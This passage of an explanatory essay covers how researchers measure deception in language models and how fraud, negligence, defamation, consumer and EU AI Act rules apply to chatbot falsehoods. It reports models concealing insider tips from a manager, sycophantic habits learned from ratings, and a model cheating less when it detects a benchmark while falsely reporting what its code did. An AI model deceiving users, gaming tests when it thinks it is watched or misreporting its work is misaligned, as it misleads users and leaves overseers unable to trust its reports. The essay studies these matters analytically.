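φ lists the truth value of each claim, with 1 for true and 0 for false. b_start and b_end list the probabilities the listener assigns to those claims at the start and at the end. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, and n is the number of messages from the speaker.

For example, a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer initially thinks each is 50% likely to exist. The buyer's beliefs are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 away from the truth. If the seller claims there is a garage and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%, the distance becomes 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so R is 0.4. If the seller then mentions the garden and the buyer's estimate for the garden also rises to 90%, the distance falls to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and R drops to zero. The truth about the garden cancels out the lie about the garage, even though the buyer still thinks a garage is 90% likely.

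Despite this flaw, the measure agreed fairly well with human judgement. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with belief misalignment. The correlation was 0.609 for a count of false statements and 0.738 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs had moved, even if they moved towards the truth. With only 60 conversations, the difference between 0.788 and 0.738 could easily be due to chance.

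Scoring the same conversations in two ways can reverse their order:

| Task | False statements | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.389 | 0.419 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| Charity | 0.167 | 0.512 |
| Bargaining | 0.398 | 0.362 |

The charity conversations had the fewest false statements and the highest belief misalignment, while the bargaining conversations had the most false statements and the lowest misalignment. (Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a misalignment of 0.512 doesn't mean that 51% of statements were deceptive.)

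This kind of measure would count a myth that an AI sincerely repeated as deception if the listener believed it. But copying can't explain much in these experiments, because the house seller's instructions included the true features of the house.

Further training to follow instructions had mixed effects. It raised Llama-3.1-70B's score in the house task from 0.20 to 0.67, but lowered the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's score in the nutrition task from 0.44 to 0.13. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that such training makes models more deceptive when misleading the listener helps them succeed at the task.

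The researchers then trained the 8B model on the house task with belief misalignment as a penalty. It scored 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-following version's 0.49. Its success at the task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Telling a larger model to be truthful did not help, as it scored 0.75. But the researchers used the same measure to train and score the model, and a model can learn to exploit the flaws in any measure, including the way this one lets truths cancel out lies. A trial with human buyers would be better evidence.

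### Changing one thing at a time

None of these scores shows why a model misled anyone. To find out, investigators can change one part of the situation and see whether the falsehood persists. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Change | Copied myth | Habit that ratings selected | Answer chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that the listener already knows the truth | No change | No change | Becomes less likely |
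| Leave the topic out of the ratings and retrain | No change | Falls to its level before the ratings | Depends on whether the model still has a reason to mislead |
| Make a different answer pay off | No change | Changes only after retraining | Changes at once |

These predictions are idealised, because any change to a prompt can affect the answer for other reasons. A habit might also depend on a cue that the change removes. The last row is still useful, because it takes training to replace a habit, while a model that chooses its answers for their effect can adjust as soon as it learns which answers work.

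Shkolnikov tried two of these changes on two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model played Alpha, a trading system that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. It then had to tell a manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured which answer the model gave the higher probability, rather than having it generate one.

This precaution does not account for false answers that models draw by chance. In a separate test, Shkolnikov showed the models records such as an equipment log and asked simple factual questions about them. The models sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned a higher probability to the true one. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one draw in five was false. A test that collects only finished answers would count those accidents as deception.

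In the trading game, Shkolnikov varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. When she didn't, Gemma's preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This matches the table's prediction for an answer chosen to mislead, and is some of the best evidence so far that a listener's knowledge can affect whether a model conceals something.

However, the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was in a positive form, but only 8 and 1 in a negative form. A settled plan to keep Amy uninformed shouldn't depend so much on phrasing.

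For the second change, Shkolnikov told the model that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns, and made concealment either protect the gains from the trade or forfeit them. A model pursuing that objective should have concealed more when concealment protected the gains and less when it forfeited them. With positively worded questions, the objective increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 points for Qwen. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered the pay-offs.

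Finally, Shkolnikov compared models given only a motive for concealment with models also given a tactic, which was to tell Amy that the trade came from public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, much more than the motive alone did. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself. However, the traditional definition of deception doesn't require such an objective.

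### Can a later answer reveal an earlier belief?

MASK infers what a model believed during one conversation from its answers in another. Ren and colleagues offer some support for this inference. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, they asked it a follow-up question that removed the pressure, and its admissions of having said something false agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

Shkolnikov's guessing game is a reason for caution about what honesty tests count as deception. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they named one, but the answers were spread across all ten. The models had no choice to report, because every run was in exactly the same state until the final question. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the conversation, the models assigned it a probability of about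 99.9%.

A later answer can therefore seem to report an earlier state that never existed. This is less of a problem for MASK than for questions about a secret number, because MASK mostly covers facts a model could have learned in training and requires consistent answers. It is a serious problem for tests that infer a belief from a single follow-up question.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, use such a follow-up to look for deception when nothing in the prompt encourages it. Their example is the question of which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. A model that always says AMD is mistaken, and one that names a different company each time is guessing. They count a model as deceiving if it says Intel but switches to AMD when the user mentions being loyal to AMD, though a habit of agreeing with users would produce the same switch.

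Their actual test is a puzzle about who can contact whom. If Ann can contact Bob and Bob can contact Cara, then Ann can contact Cara, but not the other way round. The model sees a shuffled list of such links and has to say whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In some puzzles one link is missing, so the answer is no. Wu and colleagues calculate two scores:

- The *deceptive intention score* is the logarithm of the model's accuracy on complete chains divided by its accuracy on broken ones. If these are 90% and 60%, the score is log(1.5), or about 0.41. A model with no leaning either way scores zero.
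- The *deceptive behavior score* is how often the model gets a broken chain wrong, then correctly answers a shorter question about the part with the missing link.

They also ask each question in a reversed form, to cancel out any general preference for saying "yes".

Across 16 models, both scores generally rose as the chains grew from 3 people to as many as 80, although some weaker models resorted to guessing on the longest chains. Models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other (correlation above 0.69). Of the four models that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, three tended to invent contacts and one, OpenAI's o3-mini, tended to deny them. Wu and colleagues accept that the first score can't distinguish a lie from a systematic error and that the second can't distinguish a lie from a guess, but they argue that high values on both are strong evidence of deception.

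Shkolnikov disagrees, arguing that the model's answer to an easier follow-up question doesn't show what it believed when it answered the harder one. The model's tendency towards one kind of error could come from limited ability, and nothing shows that it gains if the user believes the wrong answer.

The objection seems right. A model that tends to miss one missing link among 80 names will label the chain complete, then find the gap when the question covers fewer people. Both scores will rise together as the chain gets longer. Similarly, a student who gets a long sum wrong and a short one right isn't lying about the long one.

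Another of Wu and colleagues' results supports this explanation. They added a message in which the user expressed a strong hunch that a path existed. The two models they tested leaned further towards saying yes, but the behavior score hardly changed. If the models were now knowingly saying false things to please the user, a score that detects knowing falsehoods should have risen.

### Why labels for strategic deception are unreliable

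Developers want to build detectors that recognise deception from a model's internal activity. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception. One reason is that it is difficult to tell a tactic from a conditioned habit. The other two reasons they give also affect the tests above.

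The first is role-play. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. Under MASK's rules, this would count as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since it seemed to treat the prompt as a writing exercise.

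Smith and colleagues also asked models whether they would be likely to see MASK's prompts in real use. The Gemini models rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher.

The other difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes, as seemed to happen when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen. A contradiction between two conversations might then reflect a change in belief rather than deception.

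Some apparent lies also have innocent explanations. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which makes the answer a refusal to help rather than an attempt to deceive.

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the question of intention by detecting lies, which they define as statements that a model believes are false. Smith and colleagues see advantages in this, because lies are easier to produce in a laboratory than strategic deception and a good lie detector should catch a strategic deceiver who lies. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, decide whether lines in a role-play count as lies, and check that the prompt hasn't changed that belief. A lie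 detector would also miss paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements.

Smith and colleagues consider four other workarounds:

- Researchers could rely on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It is good evidence when a model writes that it intends to deceive, but future models may deceive without writing anything down.
- They could train a model to hold a known belief and then to lie about it. They would still have to check that the training had produced the belief.
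- They could study models that take actions as well as talk, but real tasks also allow more explanations for odd behaviour.
- They could develop detectors on simple cases and hope that these work on strategic deception. Without labelled examples of strategic deception, nobody could confirm that they do.

These problems are worst for the intent-based definition. Even if a company can't tell whether its chatbot meant to mislead anyone, it can find out from its raters and records whether it trained the chatbot to mislead people.

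### What developers report

A company's choice of test also determines which failures the public hears about. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI uses the honesty test MASK in its risk management framework. If one of xAI's models sincerely repeated a falsehood, MASK would not count it against the model.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. The card also describes the model as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. Both findings can be true because making false statements on request is different from extended scheming.

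Combining several behaviours in one score hides the differences between them. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low overall level of "misaligned behavior". That figure covered both deception by the model and its cooperation with users' misuse, so readers couldn't work out a rate for deception alone.

Anthropic has also begun to score its models' internal states during tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading these states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the state affected a concrete choice. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, awareness of being tested scored 6 or more. The traditional definition of deception requires the same kind of evidence about a different state, the expectation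 that someone will believe something false.

A model can also look more honest in a test than in ordinary use if it detects the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. On a task that tempts models to cheat, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. It hardly cheated on most other tasks in the set, but in some runs it gave false figures for what its own code did. The model would therefore rank very differently on a test that counts cheating than on one that counts false reports.

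### Choosing a remedy

Counting by cause is most useful when a developer has to decide what to fix. If the company in the example removed all 50 copied myths by correcting its training text, its count of misleading answers would fall from 100 to 50, and its count of false statements from 90 to 40. The other four totals in the table wouldn't change, so a company that measured its progress with MASK would see no improvement.

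Telling a model to be honest has the opposite limitation, in that it can't be expected to correct a myth the model sincerely repeats, because the model is already saying what it believes. Ren and colleagues added such an instruction to MASK's prompts, which raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal activity towards the patterns that go with honest answers raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, but this method has the same limitation.

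Where ratings selected a habit, the company has to change what the ratings reward. It can give raters the facts before they score, collect scores after users have seen how things turned out, or replace raters' opinions with a reliable check where one exists. Abdulhai and colleagues' penalty for misleading the listener is another option, but only where the developer already knows the facts.

As in the supplement example, better-informed raters can also reduce copied myths, but correcting the training text can't undo the effect of persuaded raters. Raters see only a small sample of the questions users ask, though, so myths on other subjects may survive. To decide where to start, a developer can check whether the falsehood was already as common before the model was trained on ratings.

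The five answers the chatbot chose in order to be believed are harder to prevent. Using informed raters removes the reward for misleading them, but a model that can tell who can check an answer might still mislead everyone else. The company could check a random sample of highly rated answers, including some rated by people who couldn't check them, and cancel the reward for any that prove false.

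## What the distinction changes in legal liability

Courts decide whether a person or company must pay compensation or change what it does. They rarely need to decide whether a chatbot deceived anyone, because nobody can sue a chatbot. The history of a falsehood matters mainly as evidence of what the company knew and what it could have done differently. How much this evidence matters depends on each rule's *mental element*, the state of mind a claimant has to prove.

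### Fraud

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the leading English case on fraud, the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. The speaker must also intend the listener to act on it. American courts apply a similar test. This test is close to the traditional philosophical definition of deceiving, in the weaker form that requires only that the speaker not believe the statement is true.

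The state of mind has to belong to someone whose knowledge counts as the company's. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how this works for software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over a program that traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether the program's owner knew the other side was making a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the program. This approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody at an AI company writes a language model's individual answers.

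Neither copying nor training on ratings is fraud while nobody at the company knows about the falsehood. But suppose a shop's engineers find, as Liang and colleagues did, that a chatbot trained on ratings usually claims features that products lack. The managers keep the chatbot because it sells more televisions. They know it makes false claims, though not which customers it will mislead. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a statement is also fraudulent if the speaker knows that it implies more confidence than the speaker has. The shop can't have much confidence in these claims, and it wants customers to rely on them.

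A fraud claim could still fail. Only the engineers may have known about the test, and courts disagree about whether they can combine what different employees know. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot also may not care whether users act on a particular answer. Fraud would be easier to prove if the company had advertised its chatbot as accurate after its own tests showed otherwise.

Knowing about a copied myth has the same effect. A supplement seller that discovers its chatbot repeating a myth and doesn't correct it because the myth brings in sales is in no better position than the television shop. A claimant can use records of training on ratings to show both what the company knew and what it gained.

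### Negligent misrepresentation

A company can also be liable for a false statement it made carelessly. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the website, the airline didn't grant the reduction after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

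The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt didn't have to prove what anyone at Air Canada believed. The airline didn't explain what kind of chatbot it was using, so the decision didn't depend on what caused the error. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and American law on negligent misrepresentation is generally narrower, covering mainly financial losses from information supplied to guide business transactions.

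The cause of an error can still affect which precautions were reasonable. Some American judges use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 100,000 customer questions a year. Copied myths mislead customers in 1% of answers, and a habit learned from ratings misleads them in 5%, at an average cost of $20 each time. The expected annual losses are $20,000 from the myths and $100,000 from the habit. If correcting the training text would cost $200,000 and giving raters the true product details would cost $10,000, the shop is careless about the habit but not about the myths. If a $5,000 filter would catch the myths, the shop is careless about both. The fact that an error was copied therefore helps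 the company only if copied errors are harder to prevent.

### Defamation

Defamation concerns false statements that damage someone's reputation. Having repeated someone else's accusation is generally no defence, so a company gains little by showing that its chatbot copied one. In the United States, however, the Constitution requires a mental element. Private individuals usually have to prove at least negligence, while public figures have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

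A Georgia court issued the first major American ruling on a chatbot in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The journalist realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. As Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Walters lost on three grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

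Walters argued that it was negligent to release a program known to invent things. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done instead. Another claimant might show that a developer knew its raters were rewarding confident inventions and that informed raters would have prevented those inventions. That would be evidence of carelessness, not just of an imperfect product. It wouldn't prove actual malice unless the people responsible also knew, or seriously suspected, that what the chatbot said about the claimant was false.

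The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. AEI (2025) welcomes this as an incentive for companies to warn users and reduce errors. Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which courts would judge it. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits before each story that it may not be true. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more.

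A claimant has a better chance of proving knowledge after complaining about the falsehood. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI products, many of them inventing crimes or accusations of crimes. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Starbuck will have to prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, not just in Google as an organisation. He had written to Google's legal department twice before the chatbot made any of the 22 statements, and Adams accepted that the people responsible might have known and done nothing. At this stage Starbuck only had to show that this was possible.

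Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, citing the AI's own answer to a question. Adams declined to disregard the allegation before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The AI's answer is weak evidence, though. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, models confidently reported choices they had never made, and a model is no more reliable about how a company trained it. Google's training records would be much better evidence. If they showed that staff had deliberately rewarded false accusations against Starbuck, they would directly support a finding of actual malice.

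Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta but dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). James Keene, a former FBI operative, is also suing Google in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint in October. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not say this.

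German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop making a false statement. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction to two publishing companies after Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked them to subscription scams (LG München I, 2026). The test was how a reasonable audience would understand the words, not what the speaker intended. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, mainly because they made claims that none of the linked pages contained, but also because they organised and summarised the search results in new words. It therefore refused Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's content. Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that the theory of liability was unusual, even though the falsehood was ordinary. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's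 *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

The Munich court worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google weren't liable, since the linked websites had never made the false claims. If the overview had accurately repeated a website's accusation, the publishers could have sued the website, which might have helped Google. But the AI didn't simply repeat an existing accusation in any of these cases, so they don't show how a court would treat an imitative falsehood.

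### Section 230

In the United States, a company might also argue that someone else provided the false information. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that another person or company provided. The service loses this protection if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a service helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

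A developer has the best case for protection from liability when its chatbot quotes a web page word for word. An imitative falsehood is harder to classify. The myth came from the many people who wrote it, but none of them wrote the sentence the user read, which the developer's program generated from patterns in all their texts.

Training on ratings weakens the defence further, because if high scores made a myth much more common, the developer's own process is the main reason users see the myth instead of the truth. A developer could reply that websites have always been able to choose which of other people's statements to promote without losing protection. That reply works better for a copied myth that ratings made more common than for a product feature the chatbot invented.

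*Walters* and *Starbuck* don't settle whether Section 230 applies. The Georgia court decided *Walters* on other grounds, and Google did not cite Section 230 in its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case.

### Misleading consumers without meaning to

Consumer protection law comes closest to Tarsney's effect-based standard. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their decisions. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent. The standard also covers omissions and paltering, which is the use of true statements to leave a false impression. Many honesty tests miss paltering.

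If a shop's chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the claim is deceptive whether the chatbot copied it from a faulty product page or learned from ratings to answer yes. The company's knowledge can still affect the penalty. For example, to obtain civil penalties for a violation of one of its rules, the Federal Trade Commission must show that the company knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew.

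The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly prohibits false or misleading information that is likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. In a 2015 case about the cable company UPC, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single customer can breach this rule, even if the company did so by mistake. A copied error in a chatbot's answer that misleads one shopper is much like the mistake UPC's staff made.

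The directive applies to businesses promoting, selling or supplying products. It clearly covers a chatbot that recommends its owner's supplements. A general-purpose chatbot that repeats a myth about another company's supplement may fall outside it, unless its developer is paid for the recommendation or has another commercial interest in the sale.

### The EU's ban on deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A decision to give up effective medical treatment might meet this test, but buying the wrong television is very unlikely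 to.

The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intent, while "effect" suggests that it doesn't. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended it to deceive. It explains that a model can learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because those techniques exploit human feedback. Both copying and selection by ratings can therefore lead to a banned system.

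The guidelines are more lenient about hallucinated output. They don't normally treat a chatbot as using a deceptive technique when it sometimes presents false information because of its known limitations, particularly if its provider has told users about them. An occasional copied myth would probably be treated the same way. A developer would find it harder to describe a habit of copying myths as an incidental limitation if its own tests showed that ratings were strengthening the habit.

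In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which commented on an earlier draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed defining deception as an intentional act by the AI system. In their account, a system intends an outcome if it had other options, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and gains from it. This would exclude simple copying and, seemingly, the robot hand, even though they use the hand as an example of deception. The adopted ban doesn't require regulators to settle such questions about a system's inner workings.

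The Act gives individuals limited help. The Munich court noted that the Act lets them complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies they have under other laws.

### Defects in design

Selection by ratings is likely to make the greatest difference in product liability. Many American courts consider a product defective in design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. Liang and colleagues' second shop chatbot, which was trained on scores given after the outcome was known, is an example of such an alternative for a system that learned a habit from ratings.

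Several lawsuits describe sycophancy as a design defect. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to validate users and make them emotionally dependent. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", asking for safety tests, independent audits and clear warnings. The letter created no new law, but companies that received it will find it hard to claim that they could not have foreseen the risk.

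A falsehood that an AI system copies from people looks more like bad information than a design defect, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability law did not apply to the ideas in the book, and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. In the *Krone* case (2021), the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

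The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about another teenager's suicide, made a similar distinction in May 2025. She allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app, but not about the ideas it expressed. The companies later agreed to settle. By that reasoning, a chatbot's tendency to agree with every user is easier to challenge than a single false sentence. But developers also choose their training data, so a claimant could argue that including known medical hoaxes was a design decision too.

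The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and doesn't require injured people to prove fault. They can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not simply for money wasted on a supplement.

The directive's preamble says that information isn't a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer is information or the behaviour of software. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could hardly use that defence for sycophancy now that researchers have studied it for years and OpenAI has publicly withdrawn a model update because of it.

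### Proposals for new rules

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) warns that companies could escape rules that depend on intention by using programs that have none. It proposes holding the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards, as the law often does when someone acts through an agent. A company shouldn't owe its customers less care because it replaced an employee with a chatbot. Under such standards, a falsehood that the system copied and one that ratings selected for would both raise the question of whether the company had taken reasonable precautions.

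One objection is that an objective standard can't replace actual malice when a public figure sues for defamation in the United States, because that requirement comes from the Constitution. Another is that it could treat a company that knowingly profits from misleading people the same as one that was merely careless. The second problem is manageable if fraud law still covers the worse cases.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose a standard that applies to the statements themselves. An AI system would commit a *negligent falsehood* if it made a statement that was unacceptably likely to be false when it could feasibly have recognised this. A copied myth would often qualify, since a model trained on the clinical trials could be expected to recognise that they contradict it. The standard would apply whether the model learned the myth from text or from ratings,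 so nobody would have to establish which. It would require someone to decide what is false, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use this power for censorship. The standard would also not cover misleading answers that are literally true.

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) discuss *careless speech*, their term for confident answers that contain subtle errors, oversimplify or leave out uncertainty. They find that existing European duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions, institutions and products. They propose a general duty for providers of language models, with open and democratic processes for working out what counts as true.

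There is some evidence that careless speech is what users notice. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who had received answers they considered deceptive. The most common complaint was oversimplification, which 53.64% reported, while 16.36% reported fabricated stories. But a duty broad enough to cover oversimplification would be hard to enforce, because every short answer leaves something out. Developers might respond by making their systems give long, heavily qualified answers that fewer people read.

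### Does "the AI deceived" excuse the company?

Describing an AI system as a deceiver need not move blame away from the company that built it, though Air Canada's defence shows that some people have reason to worry that it will. Employers are generally liable when employees deceive customers in the course of their work. By the same reasoning, a company that says its chatbot deceived someone hasn't given a reason why it shouldn't pay.

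Calling a false answer deceptive may more easily affect whom the public blames. Of the users that Zhan and colleagues surveyed, 50.45% held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading answers, 21.36% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. About a fifth therefore blamed a system that can't pay compensation or change its own training. But the survey doesn't show that the word "deceptive" led them to do so. To find out, researchers could describe the same false answer to one group as a deception and to another as an error, then compare whom they blame.

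The effect of the word "deceived" also depends on its definition. Under the intent-based definition, saying that the AI deceived someone suggests that it had aims of its own, which can make the company look like another victim. Under the selected-function definition, the same statement means that the company's training kept a behaviour because it misled people. Calling the falsehood a "hallucination" can excuse a company just as well, by making the result of a decision about ratings sound like bad luck.

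The worry would become more serious if the law gave AI systems a legal identity. According to Claims Journal, Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 for a new kind of corporation that would give legal personhood to firms that AI runs autonomously. If such a firm misled customers and had few assets, the customers might win in court but collect nothing. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance or keeping the developers and owners liable.

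### The supplement under each rule

Suppose two companies sell the anxiety supplement through chatbots. Each chatbot tells a customer that strong clinical evidence supports the supplement, and the customer buys it, stops taking a prescribed medicine and becomes seriously ill. The first company's model copied the myth from its training text. The second company's model learned to repeat it because the answer misled raters who hadn't read the clinical trials, and nobody at either company has noticed.

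| Rule | Mental element | Copied myth | Myth selected by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Knowledge or recklessness in people whose knowledge counts as the company's | No, because nobody knew | No, but records of the ratings might show that someone did know |
| Negligent misrepresentation | None, only a lack of reasonable care by the company | Likely if checking health claims was affordable | Likely if informed raters were affordable |
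| Defamation | In the US, negligence or actual malice in those responsible for publishing | No, because the myth accuses nobody | No, for the same reason |
| Section 230 defence | None; it depends on who provided the information | Weak, because the model composed the answer | Weaker, because the company's training promoted the myth |
| FTC deception standard | None | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| EU rules on commercial practices | None | Misleading | Misleading |
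| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | None, if the effect is a significant distortion | Probably not banned if it was an isolated error and users had been warned | Possibly banned if it was part of a wider misleading habit |
| US design defect | None in most strict liability claims | Difficult, because it resembles the mushroom encyclopedia | Easier, because informed raters were an alternative design |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | None | Possible for the illness, if the answer isn't mere "information" | Possible for the illness, and easier to describe as a fault in the software |

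Defamation would become relevant if the chatbots added that a named doctor had faked the unfavourable trials. Each company would then be responsible for an accusation against a real person, and the first company couldn't excuse itself by pointing to the website where it began.

Now suppose the customer's doctor writes to both companies, explaining what happened and enclosing the trials. If the managers read the letter and leave the chatbots unchanged, both companies know the myth is false when the next customer asks about it. Whether a company's model learned the myth from text or from ratings no longer matters much to that customer's fraud claim.
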